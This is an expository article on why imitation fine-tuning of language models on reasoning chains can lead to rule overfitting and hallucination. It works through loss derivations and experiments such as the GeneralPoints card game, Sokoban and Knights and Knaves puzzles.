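# Why training language models to imitate reasoning can produce rule overfitting and hallucination

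## Imitation training, rule overfitting and hallucination defined

A large language model computes a probability for each token that might come next in any stretch of text. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. To make a base model good at mathematics, programming or logic, developers commonly then train it on worked solutions, each containing a question, the written intermediate steps and the final answer. The written steps are called a reasoning chain (many papers say "chain of thought" or "trace"). Training a model to reproduce such examples is called supervised fine-tuning, or imitation training.

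The practice is standard. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call it a crucial foundation for today's reasoning models, but they also list severe overfitting and limited generalisation among its defects. A fine-tuned model may apply a method to a problem where the method does not work, which is usually called rule overfitting. It may also state something false as confidently as it states what is true, which is usually called hallucination. Researchers use both terms, as well as "memorisation", for several different measurements, which explains some of their disagreements.

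### Where the chains come from

People wrote the early reasoning chains by hand. GSM8K, for example, pairs each of about 8,500 grade-school word problems with a solution in ordinary language. Writing solutions by hand is slow, so many newer collections take their chains from a stronger model, a practice called distillation. In the typical case that *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes, a very large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, writes the chains, and developers fine-tune a model of perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters on them. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the student model can pick up more than answers from its teacher, including how it breaks up a problem, formats its work, decides when to stop and expresses uncertainty.

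A model can also generate its own chains for training. Developers sample its attempts at questions with known answers and fine-tune it on those that end correctly. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the base model solved 959 of 1,076 training inputs from ARC-AGI-2, a test made of coloured-grid puzzles. With some correct chains from earlier runs added, the training set had 1,036 examples and 17 million tokens of reasoning, and the median chain was about 12,000 tokens long. The selection checked only the final grid, so a chain with a bad step in the middle could be included if its grid was correct.

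*EntroCoT* (2026) reports that training a model on chains with a correct answer but wrong steps impairs it, and that filtering those chains out raises accuracy. *Shape of Thought* (2025) seems to conflict with this, because it finds that model-written chains, even ones that end in a wrong answer, can train a model better than correct chains written by people. The two findings can both be true, since *EntroCoT* compares a filtered dataset with the full one, while *Shape of Thought* compares model-written chains with human-written ones. *Shape of Thought* explains its result by saying that the model-written chains are closer to what the student model would have written anyway.

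### What the loss measures

Write x for the question and y for the demonstrated response, which is the chain followed by the answer. Let y₁, y₂ and so on be its tokens, and θ the model's adjustable parameters. The loss on this one example is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

that is, the negative sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each demonstrated token, given the question and all the demonstrated tokens before it. Training changes θ so as to make this number small across the whole dataset. The developers choose which tokens enter the sum. For the "thinking" version of the model in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), only the last reply and its reasoning chain count, and the earlier conversation serves as context. Within the chain the standard loss gives every token equal weight, a "so" as much as the number on which the solution turns.

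In an example with invented figures, a jacket costs 80 dollars, a shop takes 25 per cent off, and then a coupon takes off another 10 dollars. The demonstration works out what the buyer pays in three steps. Suppose the model assigns a probability close to 1 to all the wording (so the loss is close to 0) and a lower probability only to the number that ends each step.

| Demonstrated step | Probability of its last number | Contribution to the loss |
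|---|---|---|
| 25% of 80 is 20 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 80 − 20 is 60 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 60 − 10 is 50 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The loss is 1.02, using natural logarithms. In the middle row, the model assigns half of its probability to something other than "60", which contributes 0.69 to the loss. The contribution is the same whether that half goes to "sixty", which is just as correct, or to "70", which is wrong.

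Now let the demonstration contain an error: 25% of 80 is 30, 80 − 30 is 60, 60 − 10 is 50. The final answer is still right, so a filter that checks only answers keeps the chain. A model that is good at arithmetic might give "30" a probability of 0.02 and the following "60" a probability of 0.1. Its loss is then 6.32, about six times as high as before, and training reduces it by making "30" more likely after "25% of 80 is". Once the three probabilities have reached 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss is 1.02 again, the same as for the sound chain. The loss measures how closely the model matches the demonstration and has no term for whether a step follows from the one before it, so training favors valid reasoning only to the extent that the demonstrations are valid.

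Researchers in robotics and the theory of decision-making have long called this procedure behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines imitation learning as learning from an expert's demonstrations without seeing any reward, and behaviour cloning as its simplest version, where the learner only predicts the expert's next action from the current situation. Next-token training fits this definition exactly. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the loss is the logarithmic loss above. The "expert" is whoever or whatever wrote the data, and the theory does not require it to act well.

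Their mathematics also proves that cloning can work, so the formula alone does not establish that it fails. If the family of models under training can represent the expert, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall in the imitator's expected reward shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. This guarantee covers in-distribution test cases, which are new questions drawn from the same source as the training questions. It does not cover out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the training examples in some specified way.

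Experiments with deliberately corrupted reasoning chains show that the imitation loss trains a model to reproduce the chains it is given, whether or not they are valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems whose every step a program can check. In one condition, they paired each problem with the reasoning chain of an unrelated problem. The resulting models learnt to write chains that belonged to other problems and never wrote a valid one, yet they answered 82 per cent of in-distribution problems correctly, mostly because they did well on the short ones. On problems longer than any in training, accuracy fell to about 17 per cent, close to the 15 per cent that always answering zero would achieve. Shuffling a tenth of the tokens instead barely reduced accuracy, even on the longer problems, though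 again no chain passed the check. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, had found that models trained on chains unrelated to their problems did better out of distribution than models trained on correct ones, so the two sets of results conflict on how much a chain's meaning matters there. Both show that a model can benefit from a chain that does not derive the answer.

Minimising the loss over long chains may often help a model absorb the causal structure of problem-solving, but nothing in the objective compels the model to do so or keeps it from exploiting surface correlations. Yu and colleagues' claim that minimising this loss does both is therefore hard to accept.

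In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, called rollouts, and a reward scores each one. DeepSeek's mathematics and code training gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. GRPO, a widely used procedure, samples several rollouts for the same question and compares each reward with the others in the group. If one rollout in four is right, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the tokens of the right rollout more likely, because its reward is above the average, and the tokens of the other three less likely. When all four are right, or all wrong, the comparison gives no training signal. The model need not match anyone's wording, but a reward based only on the final answer does not check the steps that led to it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*,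 point out that a false statement inside a rollout with a correct answer becomes more likely along with everything else in it. Some developers do reward individual steps. Many run imitation training first and reinforcement learning second, an approach that Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, trace to DeepSeek-R1, whose developers found that using reward alone led to slow training, untidy formats and mixed languages.

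### An example, a template, or a rule with the wrong scope

A model that has trained on the jacket problem and thousands like it, and now gets such problems right, may have learned any of several quite different things from them.

The model may have memorized the example, linking this question to the answer 50, in which case it fails if the price changes to 120 dollars. Or it may have learned a solution template, a fixed series of steps tied to how the problem looks: calculate the percentage, subtract it, then subtract the coupon. The template works for 120 dollars but fails when the problem gives the jacket's final price as 50 dollars and the model has to find the original price.

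The model may instead have learned a real rule with the wrong scope, such as that a percentage reduction is always a percentage of the price on the tag. This rule solves the jacket problem with any numbers and in either direction. It fails when a shop takes 25 per cent off and, a week later, another 25 per cent off the reduced price. The second cut is 15 dollars, so the jacket costs 45, but the model subtracts 20 twice and writes 40. If every training problem had a single percentage cut, made before anything else, then "percentage of the tag price" and "percentage of the current price" produced the same chains, token for token, and so the same loss. Imitation training could not favour one rule over the other, and neither could a reward for correct answers on the same problems. Which rule the model learns then depends on its pretraining and on chance in optimisation. A few training problems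 with two cuts would have been enough to separate the two rules.

Rule overfitting is applying an inference pattern learned in training where its conditions do not hold, or where the prompt states a different rule. An example of the second case is a prompt in which a shop's notice states that both cuts are calculated from the tag price. The correct answer is 40, but a model that learned to compound cuts in training overfits if it applies that pattern and answers 45.

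*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometrical case: the words "right angle" in a question make models more likely to apply Pythagoras' theorem, even when the triangle's stated angle is not 90 degrees. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives another, found by altering competition problems. In the original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The question asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible trios, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in order, and the first must sit beside the second and the second beside the third. The three must still be consecutive, but now the second presenter has to be in the middle, which happens in a third of the orderings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude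 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, sometimes reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. It was wrong in ten of 20 attempts, and about three of those mistakes were of this kind. This example cannot show that imitation caused the error, because a finished commercial model has been through many kinds of training.

Memorisation is success that depends on the particular examples or wording seen in training and fails when these change. Generalisation is success on cases that differ from the training examples but follow the same underlying rule. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) shows how to apply these behavioural definitions, using a program that changes what one character says in a logic puzzle so that the same principle still solves it but the solution is different. Other definitions are also used. In a footnote to *SFT Memorizes, RL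 Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) use "memorisation" for the capacity to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but their experiments change a rule between training and test, so they detect rule overfitting rather than copying.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, work with information instead of behaviour. Let X be the dataset, Θ the true process that generated it and Θ̂ the trained model. What they call unintended memorisation is

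H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

where H measures remaining uncertainty in bits. This is how much the model reveals about the particular dataset to someone who already knows the process behind it. What the model holds about the process itself counts as generalisation. They give the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" as an illustration: a model that returns all 31 digits may have stored them or may have multiplied, and the output alone does not tell which.

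Rule overfitting does not fit neatly under either heading. The model that takes 25 per cent of the tag price generalises, by any ordinary test, to new prices and percentages. A test exposes the overfitting only if it changes the conditions, not just the numbers.

### What counts as a hallucination

Broadly, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. To measure hallucination, researchers need something they can count, and what they count differs between studies.

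Atmakuru and Goyal define a hallucination as a single factual statement in a reasoning chain that is false when checked against world knowledge or a given set of documents. Their example is a chain that places Mount Everest in Arizona. The statement counts even if the model retracts it in the next sentence and reaches the right answer.

Other work checks individual reasoning steps. For the word problems of Puduppully and colleagues, a program verifies that each step uses only quantities already defined, that it uses the ones the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the chain ends on the requested quantity. A step can be invalid even if every number in it is correct. For example, if two quantities both equal 21 and the chain adds the wrong one, the sum is correct but the step is invalid. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) audits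 eight model-written proofs by hand and finds that each depends on at least one premise it never establishes. One proof applies a genuine theorem in a setting that the theorem's hypotheses do not cover.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This definition requires testing the model before and after training, and it measures damage from fine-tuning. A confident invention does not count if the model never knew the answer, and the Everest chain would not count either, because its final answer is correct. Hallucination rates from these studies therefore cannot be compared as if they all measured the same thing.

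Rule overfitting leads to hallucination because a model that applies a rule outside its conditions writes down the result, such as the false statement "the second reduction is 20 dollars." The final number is sometimes right by luck, but the reasoning still relies on the false assumption that the rule's conditions were met.

Not all hallucinations come from rule overfitting. A model that gives the wrong birth year for an obscure novelist, for example, has not misapplied a rule. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a result by Kalai and Vempala that for certain classes of facts, even a calibrated model, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, must hallucinate at some minimum rate. Fine-tuning may add to this by teaching a model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. Other cases are harder to classify. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained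 models on synthetic data in which names and nationalities were correlated to varying degrees. As the correlation grew stronger, the models produced more false statements that followed it, with high confidence. This closely resembles applying a rule with the wrong scope, because the models treated an association that is usually right as if it always were.

The cases differ in the kind of error they produce. An overfitted rule leads to a particular wrong answer, such as 40 dollars for the twice-reduced jacket, not 43. More false statements after fine-tuning are evidence of hallucination, but they are evidence of rule overfitting only if they match what the trained rule would give.

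## A card game in which the values of the cards change

One way to detect rule overfitting is to train a model under one rule, state a different rule in the test prompt, and check which rule its answers follow. Chu and colleagues ran the most influential experiment of this kind. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta that accepts images and text, on a card game and a navigation task.

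In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and must combine their values into an equation that equals 24, using each card exactly once. Every training prompt specifies that jacks, queens and kings count as 10, while the test prompt specifies that they count as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions along real city streets. The training prompts require compass directions for turns, such as "northeast", while the test prompts allow only "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Each task has a text version and an image version, which also requires the model to recognise the cards or landmarks in pictures.

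### One hand under two rules

When the jack counts as 10, addition solves the hand J, 6, 4, 4, since 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24. When the jack counts as 11, the same sum is 25, and the model needs another solution, such as (11 − 6) × 4 + 4 = 24.

Each demonstration is a short record with three fields, for the cards, their numbers and the formula, and contains no reasoning chain. For this hand, a demonstration under the training rule would give the numbers as 10, 6, 4, 4 and the formula as 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes the same record when the prompt gives the jack as 11. The arithmetic is correct, but the numbers field lists the jack as 10, which contradicts the rule stated a few lines earlier in the prompt. The response shows no doubt, because the format has no place for it and every demonstration stated its numbers without qualification. The wording is assured, but Chu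 and colleagues did not measure how much probability the model put on "10", so the model may or may not have been confident in the statistical sense.

A model can also fail a hand without applying the old rule. In one exchange that Chu and colleagues print, the cards are A, 3, K and 6, and the king counts as 13. The model correctly records the king as 13 but then gives the formula (1 + 6) × 3 + 13 = 24, whose left side equals 34. A correct answer would have been (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. The model states this false equation as flatly as it stated that the jack was 10, but the training rule does not explain the error. The success rate does not distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

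The rule learned in training is easier to recognise in the navigation task. In another printed failure, the route begins with an instruction to turn right to face northwest. The prompt allows only left and right turns, but the model answers with a turn to "northwest". The instruction contains both "right" and "northwest", and in training the compass word was always the one to copy.

### Results under the new rules

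Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model by imitation, which taught it the response format. They then trained two copies of that checkpoint (a saved state of the model) with equal amounts of computation. One received more imitation training, and the other received reinforcement learning with PPO, a procedure that makes responses more likely if they earn more reward than expected. In the card game, a correct equation earned 5 points, a legal equation with the wrong total lost 1, and an equation with numbers not on the cards lost 2. A program checked each attempt and reported any failure to the model, which could try up to five times.

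| Test under the new rule | Shared starting point | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of hands solved within five attempts, and the navigation scores are the share of individual steps that match the correct route. Further imitation training lowered all four scores and reinforcement learning raised them, which is why the paper is titled *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

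The effects in the card game are modest. Reinforcement learning added 3.5 points in the text version, and the model still failed 85 per cent of the hands. The test is also harder than the training for a reason unrelated to following instructions. Every test hand contains at least one face card, so the model has to calculate with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training. The 3.4 per cent result therefore reflects both failure to use the new values and failure to calculate with them.

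The scoring probably explains why the navigation score collapsed to 1.3 per cent. "Forward" and "stop" are the same commands under both rules, so a model whose only mistake was to keep using compass words should still get many steps right. But an episode ends when the model has used up its two tries, and the printed routes all open with a turn. A model that answers that turn with "northwest" never reaches the straight stretch after it. If this explanation is right, the 1.3 per cent shows that the model used the wrong vocabulary at the start of nearly every route, but is only weak evidence of whether it could still follow directions.

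Imitation also lowered success when the rules stayed the same. When the model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones, further imitation lowered its success from 23.6 to 13.7 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 41.2. When it trained on routes in New York and was tested on cities around the world, imitation lowered its success from 16.7 to 11.1 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 77.8. Chu and colleagues found that imitation made the model worse at recognising the cards. They suspect that the many tokens of the written answer dominate the loss, so the few that record what is in the picture have too little influence. In the image version of the card game, imitation did poorly even under the training rule. They tried ten more configurations and none exceeded about 30 per cent, so the low score under the new rule is weak evidence of overfitting in that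 version.

Reinforcement learning also worked only under certain conditions. It had to follow imitation training. Without that stage every run failed, because the original Llama model wrote long, unstructured replies (in one case a Python program) that received no useful reward. But too much imitation training also prevented recovery. When reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint with less than 1 per cent step accuracy under the new navigation rule, it recovered none of the lost performance. The gains also depended on repeated attempts. Reinforcement learning improved the score under the new card rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts per hand, but by only 0.48 points with one.

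### An explanation from the loss

Chu and colleagues attribute the failure to imitation training itself. They had tried one change to the data, adding failed attempts and the checker's messages to the training prompts, and performance under the new rule still fell. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a mathematical reason why imitation should generalise worse than reinforcement learning. They rewrite the gradient of the imitation loss (the direction and size of the change that training makes to the parameters) in the same form as the reinforcement learning gradient.

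Reinforcement learning tries to increase the expected reward J. Let y be a response that the model samples for the question x, and r(x, y) its reward. The policy gradient is

∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇log p_θ(y | x) ]

where E is the average over the model's own responses. Each sampled response becomes more likely in proportion to its reward.

Imitation involves no sampling. For one question with the demonstrated response y\*, the gradient of the loss is simply

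∇L = − ∇log p_θ(y\* | x)

This can be written as a sum over all possible responses, using a factor 1[y = y\*] that equals 1 for the demonstrated response and 0 for every other:

∇L = − Σ_y 1[y = y\*] ∇log p_θ(y | x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_θ(y | x) changes nothing:

∇L = − Σ_y p_θ(y | x) · (1[y = y\*] / p_θ(y | x)) · ∇log p_θ(y | x)

But a sum in which each response is weighted by its own probability is an average over the model's responses, so

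∇L = − E[ (1 / p_θ(y | x)) · 1[y = y\*] · ∇log p_θ(y | x) ]

The minus sign appears because training lowers a loss but raises a reward. Otherwise, this is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, divided by the model's probability of giving that response. A demonstration with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 2, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a weight of 50.

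Wu and colleagues object to both parts of this reward. Exact matching gives no credit to other correct answers. For J, 6, 4, 4 under the training rule, if the demonstration is 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24, the equally correct 4 + 4 + 6 + 10 = 24 earns no reward. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about this game, noting that many hands have several solutions and that a reward for the outcome accepts them all. Wu and colleagues also argue that the weight produces very large and unstable updates on the demonstrations to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which makes the model overfit to them.

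Their remedy is to multiply the loss on each token by the token's probability, which cancels the weight. They call it Dynamic Fine-Tuning:

L_DFT(θ) = − Σₜ sg[p_θ(yₜ\* | x, y₁\*, …, yₜ₋₁\*)] · log p_θ(yₜ\* | x, y₁\*, …, yₜ₋₁\*)

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means training treats the bracket as a fixed number. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, multiplying by p leaves just ∇p. Minimizing the new loss therefore raises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities, whereas minimizing the standard loss raises the sum of their logarithms.

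In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) derive how strongly each loss pushes on a demonstrated token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, p. The push is 1 − p for the standard loss and p(1 − p) for the reweighted one.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under the standard loss | Push under the reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
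| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The standard push never exceeds 1, so at this level the new loss has no explosion to prevent. The derivation gives a weight of 50 to a response that the model would sample only one time in 50, and the two cancel in the average. In practice, the reweighting makes training nearly ignore anything to which the model assigns a low probability. This can help when the training data contains an error, as in the faulty jacket solution, which gives 25 per cent of 80 dollars as 30. A model that gives "30" a probability of 0.02 would hardly learn the mistake, but it would also hardly learn a correct step that was unfamiliar.

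The experiments fit this reading. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, scored 15.9 per cent before training, 18.0 after ordinary imitation and 31.6 with the reweighted loss. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 21.3, 23.6 and 37.2. On one set of olympiad problems, ordinary imitation lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 15.9 to 12.6 per cent, while the reweighted loss raised it to 27.1. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ordinary imitation raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent and the reweighted loss lowered it to 30.1. Wu and colleagues explain that their loss reinforces the model's existing predictions, which doesn't help when the model lacks the facts.

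Li and colleagues tested essentially the same loss across more subjects. It clearly outperformed the standard loss in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the demonstrated tokens an average probability of 0.81 before any fine-tuning. The two losses performed equally well in medicine, where the average was about 0.5. The standard loss performed better on puzzles with words drawn in text characters, where the average was about 0.01. In mathematics, the standard loss did about as well as the reweighted loss when they left out every token with a probability below 0.2. Improbable tokens therefore seem to cause the harm in mathematics, but discounting them improves on the standard loss only if the model already knows the subject fairly well.

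Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, reach a similar idea by looking at which examples a model learns from. A model trained by imitation, unlike one trained with GRPO, also learns from questions it always gets wrong. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision model only on images it had misclassified in all eight attempts, its accuracy rose by 7.1 points on ordinary photographs but fell by 14.1 points on artistic renderings of the same objects. Training on images it had sometimes got right raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the photographs and 1.4 points on the renderings.

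None of these three papers tests a rule that changes between training and test, and the 1/probability account does not easily explain the card game result. As with the two readings of the jacket discount, "write 10 for a jack" and "write the value that the prompt gives for a jack" fit every training example equally well, so neither of the two losses favours the rule that still works in the test, and the reward doesn't either. The advantage of reinforcement learning must have another source, perhaps that it preserves more of what the starting model could already do.

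### Instructions that never varied

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the training prompts. The sentence about face cards was the same in every example, so the model could learn to solve hands without using it. They call this the frozen-prompt hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 of Chu and colleagues' card demonstrations. They added a second task, Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Its demonstrations used the commands up, down, left and right, which the test prompts replaced with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols.

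Lin and colleagues reproduced the original failure. Success under the new instructions usually rose briefly during training and then fell to about zero, though Qwen kept some of its success in the card game. The replication also removes a doubt about the first experiment. In the test prompts that Chu and colleagues print, the task description gives the face cards as 11, 12 and 13, but the answer template a few lines below still counts them as 10. If the real test prompts contained the same error, a model that wrote 10 was following part of its instructions. Lin and colleagues' prompts give the current rule in both places, and Llama still failed.

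Lin and colleagues also measured validity, because a success rate doesn't distinguish a model that ignored the new rule from one that used it but failed at the arithmetic. In the card game, a response is valid if it gives the face cards their new values and contains a legal formula, even one that misses 24. Suppose the prompt sets the jack at 5 and the hand is again J, 6, 4, 4. The formula 5 + 6 + 4 + 4 is valid but unsuccessful, because it comes to 19. The formula 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 reaches 24 but is invalid, because it counts the jack as 10. A valid formula that reaches 24 is 6 × (5 − 4 ÷ 4). Validity was high early in training and then dropped quickly, except in Qwen's card game, where it stayed moderate. So the models could use a new instruction at first, but lost that ability because of imitation training.

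Low validity shows that a model did not follow the new rule, but not what it followed instead. To find out, Lin and colleagues built what they call fake environments, where the prompt states a new rule but the program scores the answer by the old one. A model that still follows the old rule should do about as well as it did in training, while a model that follows neither rule should fail under either scoring.

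Llama, trained on answers alone, solved 71 per cent of hands under the training rule and none when the prompt set all face cards to 5. When the prompt gave a new rule but the answers were scored by the old one, it solved 68 per cent. It was still playing by the old rule, as rule overfitting predicts. In Sokoban, the old-rule scores were 90 per cent for Llama and 93 per cent for Qwen. Qwen also did badly under the new rules in the card game, but it scored only 1 per cent there by the old rule, so its failures did not come from still counting face cards as 10. The new-rule scores alone would not have shown this difference between the two models.

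If constant instructions caused the problem, varying them should remove it. Lin and colleagues rewrote the training prompts so that face cards counted as 8 in one example, 9 in another, and 7, 8 and 9 in a third. Each prompt stated the mapping. In Sokoban they replaced the four commands with random words, which the prompt also explained. The card results are given below in per cent, with Llama first and Qwen second.

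| Training | All face cards 10 (training rule) | All face cards 5 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 / 61 | 0 / 23 | 0 / 6 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 82 / 78 | 64 / 71 | 6 / 7 | 4 / 3 | 0 / 1 |
| Reasoning chains | 96 / 95 | 91 / 90 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 18 / 26 |
| Reasoning chains, varied prompts | 97 / 96 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 82 / 84 | 23 / 29 |
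| Reinforcement learning after brief imitation | 92 / 93 | 87 / 80 | 76 / 80 | 65 / 69 | 37 / 22 |

Training on varied prompts raised Llama's score from 0 to 64 per cent when face cards counted as 5, and its score by the old rule fell from 68 per cent to 0. The training objective was still plain imitation, which is hard to reconcile with Chu and colleagues' view that imitation itself causes the failure. Their own test of the data varied the attempts shown to the model but never the rule, so it could not have revealed this effect.

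Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts effectively resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. That claim is too strong for the rule Chu and colleagues tested, which counts face cards as 11, 12 and 13, because the models still succeeded only 6 or 7 per cent of the time. The models had stopped playing by the old rule, but the new one required calculating with numbers above 10, and short answers had not taught them how to do that.

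They also tried penalising changes to the model's parameters during fine-tuning, to keep it close to the original. A light penalty raised Llama's success when face cards counted as 5 from 0 to 17 per cent, but cut its success under the training rule from 71 to 56 per cent. This gives some support to the idea that imitation overwrites an existing ability and that reinforcement learning disturbs it less. However, varied prompts worked far better and did not reduce success under the training rule.

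### Adding the reasoning

When the demonstrations included reasoning chains, success at 11, 12 and 13 rose to 86 per cent for both models, and from 2 to 80 per cent on hands with a number between 14 and 19. Five-card hands stayed difficult. In the hardest version of Sokoban, with a larger grid and two boxes, combining reasoning chains with varied prompts raised Qwen's success rate from 19 to 40 per cent and Llama's from 8 to 30.

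The results for chains without varied prompts do not fit the frozen-prompt hypothesis well. Face cards counted as 10 in every example of that training set, as before, but both models still solved about 90 per cent of hands when the prompt set them to 5. In this game, the models evidently ignored a constant instruction only when they were also trained on short answers. Lin and colleagues do not isolate the reason. Perhaps a model that writes out its reasoning keeps copying the card values from the prompt, as it would have done before fine-tuning, while a model that must answer at once learns a direct route from "J" to "10". The hypothesis fits the Sokoban results better. With arbitrary symbols as commands, chains alone gave 22 per cent for Qwen and 21 for Llama, while chains with varied prompts gave 100 and 99.

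This limits how widely the original result applies. Chu and colleagues trained on three-field records, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) lists the absence of long reasoning chains among the conditions behind their conclusion. Yu and colleagues, surveying the later work, likewise suggest that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent inability to generalise. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the amount of data is another such condition. The card game is good evidence about models that learn to give answers under one unchanging instruction, but much weaker evidence about models that learn from long worked solutions.

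Lin and colleagues' comparison with reinforcement learning is less well supported than their diagnosis. To get the chains, they trained a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, sampled 16 responses per question and kept the correct ones. The best imitation-trained models were therefore copying the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning. This shows that imitation can pass on such behaviour, but not that imitation could have produced it in the first place. The reinforcement learning they compared against was also sometimes weak. In Sokoban it brought Llama to only 43 per cent on the training version of the puzzle, where imitation with chains reached 99. For every method, they also reported the checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions, a choice that requires already knowing the results under the new rules.

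### When the training stops

The choice of checkpoint matters greatly in this game. Jin and colleagues repeated the card and navigation experiments with a Llama and a Qwen model, testing them at many points during imitation training. In the card game, Llama had learned the response format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy with face cards at 11, 12 and 13 kept rising until about checkpoint 140, then declined. Throughout, its accuracy under the training rule improved and its loss on new hands under that rule fell, so a developer who tracked only those two measures would see no reason to stop training.

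Jin and colleagues then started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. It recovered part of the lost accuracy, but only when it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model was solving roughly 40 to 80 per cent of hands under the training rule. Outside that range, they argue, the rewards were too uniformly good or bad to guide the training. Even within it, reinforcement learning generally did not beat the best score that imitation alone had reached earlier. When they compared the final checkpoints, they reproduced the gap between the two methods that Chu and colleagues had found. But in all three of their tasks, an earlier imitation checkpoint did better under the changed conditions than the model after reinforcement learning.

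## Logic puzzles and letter codes altered after training

In the card game, the rule changed between training and test. Another way to test a model is to keep the rule but alter the problem slightly, so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. Xie, Huang and colleagues built such a test in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. Their fine-tuned models memorised many of the training puzzles but also got better at new ones.

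### A puzzle and its altered version

The test uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, set on an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out who is which. In one example, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, in other words, that they are the same kind.

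Jacob claims that he and Oliver are alike. Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, the two differ and his claim is false, but knights never lie. If Jacob is a knave, the two are alike and his claim is true, but knaves never tell the truth. Both cases are impossible, so Oliver must be a knight. What he says is therefore true, and Jacob is a knave. This fits Jacob's claim, which is false.

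Changing one word makes Oliver say he is a knight and Jacob is a *knight*. Oliver is still a knight, because the argument about him used only Jacob's statement, but Oliver's statement now makes Jacob a knight too. A model that has memorised the original answer will still call Jacob a knave, which would mean that Oliver, a knight, has lied.

The program that makes these alterations looks for versions with exactly one solution. Xie and colleagues then compute a memorisation score:

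score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Accuracy is the share of puzzles that the model solves in their original form. Consistency is the share of those that it still solves after the alteration. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the alteration, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. It solved 36 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form. A low score is a good sign only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves just 10 of the 100 puzzles and fails 8 of those after the alteration scores 0.08.

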